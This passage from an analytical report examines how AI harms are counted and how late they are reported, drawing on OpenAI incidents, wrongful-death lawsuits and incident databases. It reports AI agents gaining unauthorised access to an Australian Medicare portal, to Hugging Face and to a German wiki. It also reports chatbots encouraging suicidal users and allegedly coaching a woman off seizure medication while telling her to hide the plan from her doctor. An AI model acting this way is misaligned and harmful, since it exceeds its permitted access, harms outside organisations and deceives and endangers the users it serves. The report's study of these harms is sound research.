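Suppose that, of the 1.2 million people flagged for suicidal planning in one week, 30 in every 100,000 later came to serious harm, and that 28 in every 100,000 would have done so without the chatbot. Suppose also that half of the harms caused by the chatbot fell on people the system had not flagged. The chatbot would then have caused 24 harms among flagged users and 24 among the rest, or 0.06 per million weekly users. These three assumptions are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the baseline rate of 28 in 100,000. If the baseline were 29, the total would halve, and if it were 31, the chatbot would have prevented more harm among flagged users than it caused.

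To estimate p, researchers have to follow people through medical or death records, and to estimate b, they have to compare those people with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. To estimate c, they have to start from known harms and work back to the logs. They must also decide how long to follow people, since a signal could look harmless after three months and still be followed by harm in the eighth month.

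### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. The company says it banned the account but did not refer it to them because it saw no sign of "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the 18-year-old behind the account killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Geo News, *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, 2026).

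OpenAI's log contained a warning sign but no record of what happened afterward. The ban made the outcome harder to see because it ended the record for that account. The user continued with a second account, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. An analyst who treated each account as a separate person would have counted two users, one of them banned, and seen only part of the person's history in each account's log.

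Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the link to ChatGPT on 21 February, so the reporting delay, measured from the killings, was under three weeks. The eight months in the headline are the time between OpenAI flagging the suspect and the shooting. Few AI harms are likely to surface so fast. Police investigate a mass shooting at once and look into the killer's motives and plans, whereas the Rottenberg family had no reason to look for a chatbot log.

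Whether ChatGPT contributed to the violence remains in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the province alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent ideas, that the company's reviewers judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, and that its leaders refused. OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint. The attorney general said in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the company gave the chats to the police after the shooting but refused to show them to the province. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police, but this was not an admission that ChatGPT influenced the shooter.

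This case became known because a shooting followed, so researchers can't tell from it alone how well such a flag predicts violence. To estimate p for violent conversations, they would need to know what became of everyone whose account OpenAI banned for similar reasons, including those who never hurt anyone.

### Conversations outside the provider's view

Providers' logs are an incomplete record even of signs of possible harm, because users can delete chats. Deletion affects a live count less than a later search, since a system that scans messages as they arrive can flag a conversation before the user deletes it. People may be more likely to delete their most painful or incriminating conversations, which would make the remaining logs milder than the full set.

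Many people use an AI model through another company's product, such as a tutoring app or a customer service line. If the contract stops the provider from keeping or reading those conversations, any signals in them will be missing from its count. The business that runs the product may have a fuller log and may be the first to hear when a customer comes to harm, but it may lack the staff or software to search for signs of suicidal planning. A weekly rate for ChatGPT users doesn't cover people who use an OpenAI model through another company's product.

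People also split their use between products. Suppose a teenager confides in a companion app, asks a general chatbot about medicines, and uses a third service for homework. The first company's logs show loneliness, the second's show what could be a question for a biology class, and the third's show nothing unusual. The warning signs are clear only to someone who has all three logs. After a death, that person is more likely to be a parent with the teenager's phone than an employee of any of the companies.

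### A record that nobody had read

Providers' logs sometimes record the harm itself. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software, such as a web browser, so its logs include its actions as well as its words. If an agent breaks into someone else's system, the provider's logs include the break-in.

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an experimental OpenAI model was answering a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached any patient's records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made a similar statement.

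OpenAI found the intrusion only after a different one had prompted it to look. In July it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it then began to search older activity for other victims. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, describes a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Using Australian dates throughout, the delay breaks down as follows:

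| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Access to the portal, 19 June | OpenAI's security team has documented it, 12 August | 54 |
| Notification | 12 August | OpenAI emails the agency, 10 September | 29 |
| Publication | 10 September | The government announces the breach, 24 September | 14 |
| Total | 19 June | 24 September | 97 |

The time from access to notification was 83 days, whether counted in Australian or US dates. The widely quoted figure of 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, mixes the two by counting from the US date of the access to the Australian date of the email. The access took place at about four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in Australia, which was still 9 September in California.

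OpenAI had the evidence of the intrusion the whole time, but more than half of the 97 days passed before anyone there is known to have noticed it. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not noticed it either. Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

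News reports disagree about when OpenAI discovered the incident. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) dates the discovery to mid-August, and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of its text. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 11 August, which fits the tabled documents well because the afternoon of 11 August in California is already 12 August in Australia. The documents show only that the security team had written up the incident by that date, so someone may have noticed it a little earlier.

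TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* dates OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion to mid-August in one passage and July in another, and concludes that the most significant delay came between discovery and disclosure. That delay would be the longest only if OpenAI had found the intrusion before the end of July. The July date is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account and may come from confusion with the Hugging Face incident, which set off the search.

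OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese called the wait unacceptable, along with the manner of notification, which was simply an email to a public mailbox for tips about security flaws. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, largely conceded the point on 6 October, when he told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

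The government added to the delay. Services Australia's security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the mailbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. If so, a similar intrusion today might take hours to discover instead of 54 days. Notification and publication, which together took 43 days, depend on what people decide to do with the alert.

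### What a company's count measures

The number of incidents that a company finds depends on how hard it looks. By early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records and had notified over 100 organisations, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. The company was working back month by month, and Kwon said the review would go back to November 2025. The count for past months can therefore grow as the search continues. OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed four Australian bodies whose websites its models had used while doing research, and the company later added a fifth.

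Suppose agents cause 50 intrusions every month, and the company has searched 80% of June's records but only 10% of March's. If the search finds every intrusion in the records it covers, the company will report 40 for June and five for March, and intrusions will seem to have risen eightfold in three months. A rival with as many intrusions that never searched its records would report none. The chain ladder is little help because it uses past reporting delays to predict later ones, and these delays depend on when the search team reaches each incident, so they can vary widely from month to month.

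Changes in policy can have the same effect. OpenAI now says its criteria for referring users to the police are flexible enough to cover users who haven't named a target, a method or a time. It has also said it would refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account if it found the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Police referrals could therefore rise without any increase in violent users.

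Much of this distortion would disappear if a company drew a random sample of runs every month, searched it the same way each time, and published both the number of incidents and the number of runs searched. Rates such as OpenAI's weekly percentages come closer to this than a list of incidents does, because they have a denominator.

Company totals also tend to combine harms done, harms prevented and events that may not have been harmful. The four Australian cases in OpenAI's statement show this mix. At Services Australia, the model entered a system without authorisation. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get around access controls failed, and the material the agents downloaded appears to have been public. In Victoria, OpenAI could not tell whether outsiders should have been able to reach the information. The total of more than 100 notified organisations is also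 mixed, because OpenAI says it errs on the side of notifying when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. That policy lets the organisations investigate, but it makes the total a poor measure of damage.

Counts of banned accounts are also a poor measure of harm prevented unless the company knows what the banned users did next. A tally of OpenAI's enforcement actions for June 2025 would have listed the Tumbler Ridge account as a threat the company had dealt with. Eight months later, the same ban looked like a missed warning.

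Companies also choose what to publish and when. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced regular disclosure of cases in which models act against their instructions or safety limits, and six reports accompanied it. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company acknowledged that it had previously disclosed such cases irregularly, often waiting until it could combine several in one report. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases should not be taken to indicate how often misalignment occurs.

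The new framework has three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but has set no deadline for complex ones. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting an outside party go on the slow track. This delay can protect victims, since announcing a security flaw before it is fixed could invite further attacks, but it also means that incidents with victims will tend to appear later than those without. The newest part of the published record will therefore look milder than what has happened. For example, the Medicare intrusion was missing from the reports of 16 September, although OpenAI had known about it for a month and had emailed the agency six days earlier.

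Some incidents become public only because people outside the company reveal them. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* says OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. Reuters also found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

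## What lawsuits reveal, and how late

A company chooses which of its own incidents to publish, and when. It has much less control over lawsuits, because a bereaved family can file one regardless of what the company has disclosed. The complaint, which opens a civil case, names the product and usually gives the date of death, and the court records the filing date. The reporting delay is therefore easy to measure, at least when a family sues.

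### From death to filing

In each of these sixteen cases, relatives or their lawyers blamed a chatbot for at least one death. The count of days starts at the death, although the harm may have begun earlier.

| Who died | Chatbot | Death | Lawsuit | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI | 8 November 2023 | 16 September 2025 | 678 |
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | About 240 |
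| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 |
| Tiru Chabba | ChatGPT | April 2025 | May 2026 | About 390 |
| Sam Nelson, 19 | ChatGPT | 31 May 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 346 |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | ChatGPT | 2 June 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 157 |
| Alice Carrier, 24 | ChatGPT | 2 July 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 344 |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | ChatGPT | 25 July 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 104 |
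| Joshua Enneking, 26 | ChatGPT | 3 or 4 August 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 94 or 95 |
| Suzanne Adams, 83 | ChatGPT | 5 August 2025 | By 11 December 2025 | Up to 128 |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | ChatGPT | August 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 67 to 97 |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | Google's Gemini | 2 October 2025 | 4 March 2026 | 153 |
| Austin Gordon, 40 | ChatGPT | By 2 November 2025 | January 2026 | About 70 |
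| Eight people in Tumbler Ridge | ChatGPT | 10 February 2026 | 29 April 2026 | 78 |
| Bowen Wan, 31 | ChatGPT | About 12 February 2026 | 27 October 2026 | 257 |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | 22 April 2026 | By 16 October 2026 | Up to 177 |

The Adams, Chabba and Tumbler Ridge suits concern people whom a chatbot user killed or is accused of killing. In the other thirteen cases the user died.

The median delay is 155 days, or about five months. Delays range from about 70 to 678 days, and a few long ones raise the mean to roughly 215. Some dates are approximate, but none is close enough to the middle of the list to change the median. The press sometimes reported on a case before the lawsuit was filed. The Wall Street Journal reported on the ChatGPT conversations of Adams's son 24 days after he killed her, more than three months before the suit.

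Many of the exact dates come from the families' lawyers. The law firm Edelson PC (2026) gives the dates of death in the Raine, Adams, Gavalas and Tumbler Ridge cases, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) confirms the dates of death and filing for Raine. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* gives the date of death for Nelson, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) gives the filing date. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera's *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready* (CNN, 2025) gives both dates for Shamblin, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209* gives those for Peralta.

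The sources occasionally differ by a day. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* puts Lacey's death on 2 June, while a joint press release on the November suits, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026* (2025), puts it on the night of 1 June. Two filing dates in the table are the latest possible dates, based on Fortune's (2025) coverage of the Adams suit on 11 December and Tech Justice Law's (2026) announcement of the Habib suit on 16 October.

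### Deaths still missing from the docket

The five-month median leaves out every death over which a family has not yet sued, which is another example of right truncation. Enough time has passed since the table was compiled for the effect to be visible.

By the end of 2025, families had sued over six of that year's deaths. The median delay from death to lawsuit was 116 days, and the longest was 157. During 2026, relatives filed five more suits over deaths in 2025, three of them more than eleven months after the death. The median delay for 2025 deaths is now 137 days, and the longest is about 390. An analyst at the end of 2025 would have seen just over half of the cases known today, and no delay longer than about five months.

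The reverse-time method described earlier can correct for this, with 5 December 2026 as the cut-off. For delays of up to 13 months, the correction raises the median only from 153 days to 157, because 13 of the 16 cases are more than 13 months old.

There is almost no data on longer delays. Only the Peralta and Setzer deaths happened early enough for a 678-day delay to be visible by now, and one of those two suits took that long. From this, the method gives an estimate that half of all delays exceed 13 months, which would move the overall median from five months to about thirteen. However, the 95% confidence interval for a share based on one case out of two runs from about 1% to 99%.

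There is also reason to doubt that the Peralta delay is typical. Juliana Peralta died a few months before Sewell Setzer, but her parents sued eleven months after his mother did. A family bereaved today can find a specialist lawyer in an afternoon, but when Juliana died, nobody in the United States had yet brought such a case. A Texas mother who sued Character.AI in the autumn of 2024 over harm to her son, who survived, told senators that hers was only the second product liability suit of its kind in the country (A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*).

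### How long families have to sue

Sixteen cases can't show how long the slowest suits take, but the law sets some limits. Most of these families sued in California, where section 335.1 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows two years to sue over a death caused by a wrongful act or neglect. A court may apply another state's limit to a death that happened there. Colorado also allows two years for most wrongful-death suits. Juliana Peralta's parents filed 53 days before the second anniversary of her death.

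Under a two-year limit for filing suit, the parents of a child who died on the same day as Adam Raine could still sue until 11 April 2027. Fourteen of the sixteen cases in the table concern deaths within the past two years, so the number of suits over deaths in any of those months could still rise. An analyst who treated a month's deaths as fully reported after five months would do so about nineteen months too early.

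Some claims can be filed much later than two years after the harm. California pauses the filing deadline while the person entitled to sue is under 18. In a death case that person is a surviving relative, so the rule gives no extra time to the parents of a dead teenager. But a four-year-old whose father died could sue until the age of 20, sixteen years after the death, and a child who was harmed at 13 and survived would have seven years to sue.

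Late discovery can also delay the start of the time limit for suing. In *Norgart v. Upjohn* (1999), the parents of a woman who had died by suicide sued the maker of her sleeping pills six years after her death. The California Supreme Court accepted that the time limit can start when relatives have reason to suspect wrongdoing, but held that these parents had suspected it soon after the death and sued too late. Finding a chat log three years after a death might therefore extend a family's time to sue if they had suspected no one until then, but might not if they had already blamed a therapist at the funeral.

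Complaints also combine claims with different time limits. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability, and one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which has a four-year limit. Few families would bring that last claim alone, because the law mainly offers court orders and the return of money, but the claim could allow a case to proceed if the others were filed too late.

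Medical malpractice has a much longer record of late claims. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and a third took six years or more. Those figures include the time spent settling or trying the case, so the interval from injury to claim is shorter. Even so, chatbot litigation is too young to contain delays of that length. Patients also know who treated them, which gives them an advantage over the families of chatbot users.

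California generally bars malpractice claims filed more than three years after the injury, even when the patient discovers the injury later. Its ordinary time limit for wrongful-death claims has no such cutoff, so a chatbot claim that depends on late discovery could in principle be filed after a comparable claim against a doctor would have expired.

### Bowen Wan and the model withdrawn a day later

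Bowen Wan, a software engineer from China who lived in Seattle, had suffered from epilepsy since she was 14. She had been on disability leave from Amazon since 2021 and began using ChatGPT in 2023. By 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week on average, according to a New York Times investigation carried in The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT’s medical advice led to tragedy*. (The New York Times is itself suing OpenAI, over copyright.)

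In November 2025 Amazon told her her job would end the following February. She needed a new job to stay in the United States, and she feared that lamotrigine, a drug that had helped reduce her seizures, was slowing her speech and would hurt her in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it.

The chatbot at first suggested medical supervision. Her parents' complaint alleges that GPT-4o then drew up a day-by-day plan that took her from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days. The complaint also alleges that the model advised her to hide the plan at a doctor's appointment on 29 January and praised her for refusing a blood test. OpenAI announced the same day that it would retire GPT-4o.

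She became confused within days of starting the taper, and lost stretches of time. The newspaper counted at least 158 times she raised a concern with the chatbot about coming off the drug. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, said he would never have considered such a taper for her. He hadn't known she used ChatGPT to help write some of her earlier messages to him.

The final days and the lawsuit went as follows, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* and City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*:

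| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after death |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | She tells ChatGPT of a seizure and difficulty speaking | – |
| About 10 February | Last dose of lamotrigine | – |
| 11 February | Last message, about pain in her head | – |
| About 12 February | Death, as the medical examiner estimates it | 0 |
| 13 February | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 1 |
| 14 February | A family friend finds her body | 2 |
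| 27 October | Her parents sue OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco | 257 |

The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her father already knew she was cutting her dose, because she had told him in a phone call during which she appeared to have a seizure. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Helped Woman Quit Seizure Medication in 25 Days* reports that he learned of the chatbot's part only after her death, when he went through her conversations. None of these accounts dates that discovery, so it is unclear how much of the 257 days came before it and how much was spent preparing the case.

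OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the model involved was no longer available and newer ones were better at recognising urgent situations. It had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK published *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

The case shows how incomplete the record of lawsuits over a model can be when the model is withdrawn. In the table, twelve of the ChatGPT cases concern deaths before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Relatives had filed seven of them by the day of the removal and filed the other five later. Not all twelve necessarily involve GPT-4o. Anyone who counted the lawsuits that day to compare GPT-4o with its successor would have missed more than 40% of the cases now known.

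Lawsuits about the successor model are then delayed in the same way. Mathias Habib died ten weeks after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, and his family's suit became public almost six months after that, so no public lawsuit mentioned his death for most of the summer.

### What a complaint can establish

A complaint proves that someone sued over a particular product on a particular date. It can also reveal evidence that the provider had not made public. The Raines, for instance, allege that OpenAI's own system repeatedly flagged their son's messages for self-harm. The court has to decide whether the allegations are true, and plaintiffs often revise them, as the Raines did in a *First Amended Complaint*.

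Quotations from a chat log are stronger evidence than most allegations because others can check them. Kuznia and colleagues read nearly 70 pages of Shamblin's last conversation, along with excerpts from thousands more, and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him as he discussed suicide. It first gave him a crisis hotline number after about four and a half hours. The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show what Shamblin would have done if it had replied differently or never existed.

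OpenAI's defence in the Raine case centres on causation. In November 2025, three months after the suit, the company answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a passage in which OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of the product "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed".

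The figure of 100 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The conversations went on for about seven months, and a chatbot could recommend a helpline many times and still do harm in other messages, which is roughly what his parents allege. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Its point about his earlier history is harder to answer, because some people who confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot would have died even if they had never used one. A court can weigh whether that was true of one person, but researchers would need the comparison groups described in the previous section to settle the question for users in general.

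The Wan case has more physical evidence. A test after her death found lamotrigine at about a fifth of the lowest level usually considered therapeutic, which fits the plan in the log. But epilepsy can kill even people who take their medicine, and her father said that she had sometimes adjusted her drugs on her own. Her parents argue that without the chatbot she wouldn't have stopped taking lamotrigine, or would have stopped more slowly.

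Early court rulings add little on this question. In May 2025 a federal judge let the Setzer case go forward, but at that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

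An analyst who counts filings as harms will therefore count some deaths that a chatbot did not cause. Research on malpractice gives an idea of how large this overcount can be. In the study by Studdert and colleagues, reviewers found no medical error in 37% of the claims. There is no comparable figure for chatbots. Unfounded claims also complicate any correction for delay, because the chain-ladder method scales them up along with the sound ones.

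### How cases get into court

In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) matched hospital records from New York State with claims against doctors and hospitals, and estimated that only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. The share of chatbot deaths that lead to a claim could be far higher, since families are more likely to sue over a death than over a minor injury, or lower, because so many families may never see the chatbot's log.

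In the Lacey case, the boy had deleted most of his conversations, but the last one was among the few that survived, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center. Tech Justice Law's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* recounts that Alice Carrier's mother found her daughter's chats while going through her devices. Without those chats, neither family would have had much reason to call a lawyer.

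Lawyers then choose among the families who call. Edelson PC is paid a share of what it wins and nothing if it loses, so it has to favour cases that look winnable against defendants who can pay. It also advertises that it was the first to bring several kinds of AI case, including one linking a chatbot to a killing. A firm that wants to be first has less reason to take a suicide case that resembles many earlier ones. Other firms may take it, but perhaps later and with less publicity.

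The lawyers' timetable also shapes the measured delays. On 6 November 2025 two organisations filed seven suits together, four of them over deaths. The delays in those four cases range from 67 to 157 days only because the people died on different dates. The suits came 72 days after the Raines filed theirs. Publicity from the Raine case may have prompted some of these families to come forward, though the filing dates alone can't show that.

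In June 2026 Tech Justice Law counted 12 cases in the proceeding that groups claims against OpenAI before one San Francisco court. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 by 1 December. The increase could reflect more harm, more lawyers, more bereaved families hearing about the earlier suits, or older cases joining the group. Some of the claims are by survivors, whose harm is harder to date. Three of the seven plaintiffs in November 2025 were survivors, and they described delusions, lost jobs or debt that built up over months.

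Some disputes are never filed in court. A company can settle with a family before it sues, usually on condition that both sides keep quiet, and terms of service can require arbitration, a private hearing that leaves little or no public record. Both lower the fraction of harms that get reported. A settlement after filing affects that fraction less, because the complaint normally stays public, but it can end the case before the company has to hand over its internal records.

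### When a state sues

At the start of June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, according to The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026). The state accuses the company of deceptive practices and of ignoring warnings that its products could encourage self-harm and violence. A state can sue without waiting for a bereaved family to bring a case, and it can seek penalties for how a company sold a product without proving that the product caused a particular death. State investigators can also demand documents before the state sues, which private plaintiffs usually can't.

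State lawsuits have so far added little to the count of deaths. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier focused his announcement on the death of Joshua Enneking, whose mother had sued seven months earlier. A researcher who added state suits to private ones would count that death twice, and one who used only state suits would put the delay between the death and the lawsuit at about ten months instead of three. State suits don't necessarily provide firmer evidence either. In the Florida complaint, the Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and alleges the rest "upon information and belief".

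## News reports and the incident databases built on them

The press reports many harms that don't appear in lawsuits, including Sophie Rottenberg's death, fake videos of politicians, and minor crashes involving self-driving cars. Most published counts of AI incidents come from databases of news reports. These counts depend on when journalists publish, when somebody adds the article to a database, and how editors or software decide which articles describe the same event.

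### From articles to incidents

Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and an editor groups each article with any others about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a copy of the database from March 2025, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between one and 58 reports per incident. Most submitters had sent one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. By 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions. With so few regular contributors, the number of new submissions could drop because one of them stopped contributing for a while.

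The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. It receives clusters of related articles from a news-tracking service, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. This produces far more entries than the AI Incident Database, which had 1,460 incidents when the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Some of the difference comes from counting the same event repeatedly. The OECD's software groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so it may count a later article as a separate event. If a newspaper reports a death in March, the family sues in May and a judge rules in November, the software could record three incidents. Cases that unfold slowly can therefore be counted more often than quick ones.

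Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the subject, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but the number of harms covered by each entry varied enormously. It returned 12 matches for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and the other three were broad stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers used a language model to count harms instead of entries, the total was between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two of the broad stories.

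The two databases also differ in the dates they record. The AI Incident Database has a date for the incident, a date for each report and details of each submission. An analyst could use these to separate the time a journalist took to publish from the time a volunteer took to submit the article, but the incident date is sometimes just the publication date, as in the Rottenberg entry. An OECD entry is built from a cluster of news articles, so the date the monitor lists for the event may be that of a lawsuit or a later feature rather than of the harm.

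### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to measure reporting delays in two fields, subtracting the incident date from the report date. In their glossary, the delay ends when an incident is recorded or published in a database, but some of the delays they found are so short that the report date is more likely to be the day the article came out. If so, their figures leave out any further wait for a volunteer to submit the article.

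For self-driving cars they had 75 incidents and 565 reports, from July 2014 to February 2025, and the mean delay was 170 days. They also fitted a log-normal curve, which assumes that the logarithm of the delay follows a normal distribution. It described the data better than an exponential or a Weibull curve. The fitted logarithms have a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59, with delays measured in days, and the rest follows from those two numbers:

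- median: e^2.84 ≈ 17 days
- 90th percentile: e^(2.84 + 1.282 × 2.59) ≈ 470 days
- 95th percentile: e^(2.84 + 1.645 × 2.59) ≈ 1,210 days
- mean: e^(2.84 + 2.59²/2) ≈ 490 days

According to the curve, half of all reports appear within two and a half weeks, but one in twenty takes more than three years.

The fitted curve's mean of 490 days is almost three times the observed mean of 170. Much of the gap arises because Abraham and colleagues discarded negative delays and delays longer than five years, which together typically made up 8% to 13% of records. Only 3.6% of delays on the curve exceed five years, but they account for nearly four-fifths of its mean. Cutting the curve off at five years lowers its mean to about 110 days, below the observed mean.

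The observed and fitted 95th percentiles also differ, and this discrepancy is harder to explain. The researchers give the observed value as six months and used it to decide how many recent months needed correcting for late reports. On the fitted curve, it is more than three years, and 18% of reports arrive after six months. The six-month figure is also hard to reconcile with the mean of 170 days. If half of all delays were 17 days or less, 95% were within six months and none exceeded five years, the mean could be that high only if nearly all the delays were close to those upper limits.

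The figures may be averages of different things, because Abraham and colleagues do not state whether the 170 days is a mean over the 75 incidents or over the 565 reports about them. A fatal crash that newspapers still cover four years later would raise the mean over reports much more than the mean over incidents. Only the first report of each incident matters for estimating how many incidents are still unknown, so a mean over all reports would overstate the delay.

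The share of reports still to come after two years depends on the shape of the curve. It would be only 1.4% under an exponential curve with a mean of 170 days, but it is 7% under the fitted log-normal, even though half of the log-normal's reports arrive in the first 17 days. An analyst who saw how quickly the first reports came in could easily stop waiting too soon.

Deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI, seem to be reported much faster. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Incidents from before 2019 often took several years to come to light. After 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents were reported within four months.

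Some of that speed is probably real, because a fake video of a celebrity is meant to be seen and a reporter can watch it on the day it appears. But right truncation must account for some of the apparent improvement. An incident from the summer of 2025 could be in the data by September only if it was reported within a few months, while one from 2018 could have been reported up to seven years later. Some delays may also be recorded as zero because an editor didn't know when a fake first circulated and used the date of the article. A median of one day is therefore good evidence that the press reports some deepfakes almost at once, but weaker evidence about deepfakes that circulate privately, such as a sexual image passed around a school.

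### A check against compulsory crash reports

For self-driving cars, there is a record that doesn't depend on journalists. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the press-based incidents month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the period as 85 months, although those dates span 74.)

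The AI Incident Database listed at most four incidents in any month, while the state's count reached 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. Shifting one series against the other by up to six months in either direction produced no statistically significant correlation. The highest was 0.199, with the database two months behind the state's count.

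They also sorted the months in each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level of incidents and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses this as a share of the possible improvement on chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

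A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement. More than half of the months could not have matched, because the database had no incidents in them while California had at least one collision in each. The phases agreed in about 13 of the 39 months when the database had an incident.

Delay explains little of this mismatch. If every report had come two months late, shifting the series by two months would have aligned them. Real delays vary from days to years, so no single shift could fully correct for them. But according to the appendix, the monthly incident counts use the date of the incident, not the date of the report. Late reports leave gaps in such counts, mainly in the newest months, but don't move older crashes into the wrong month.

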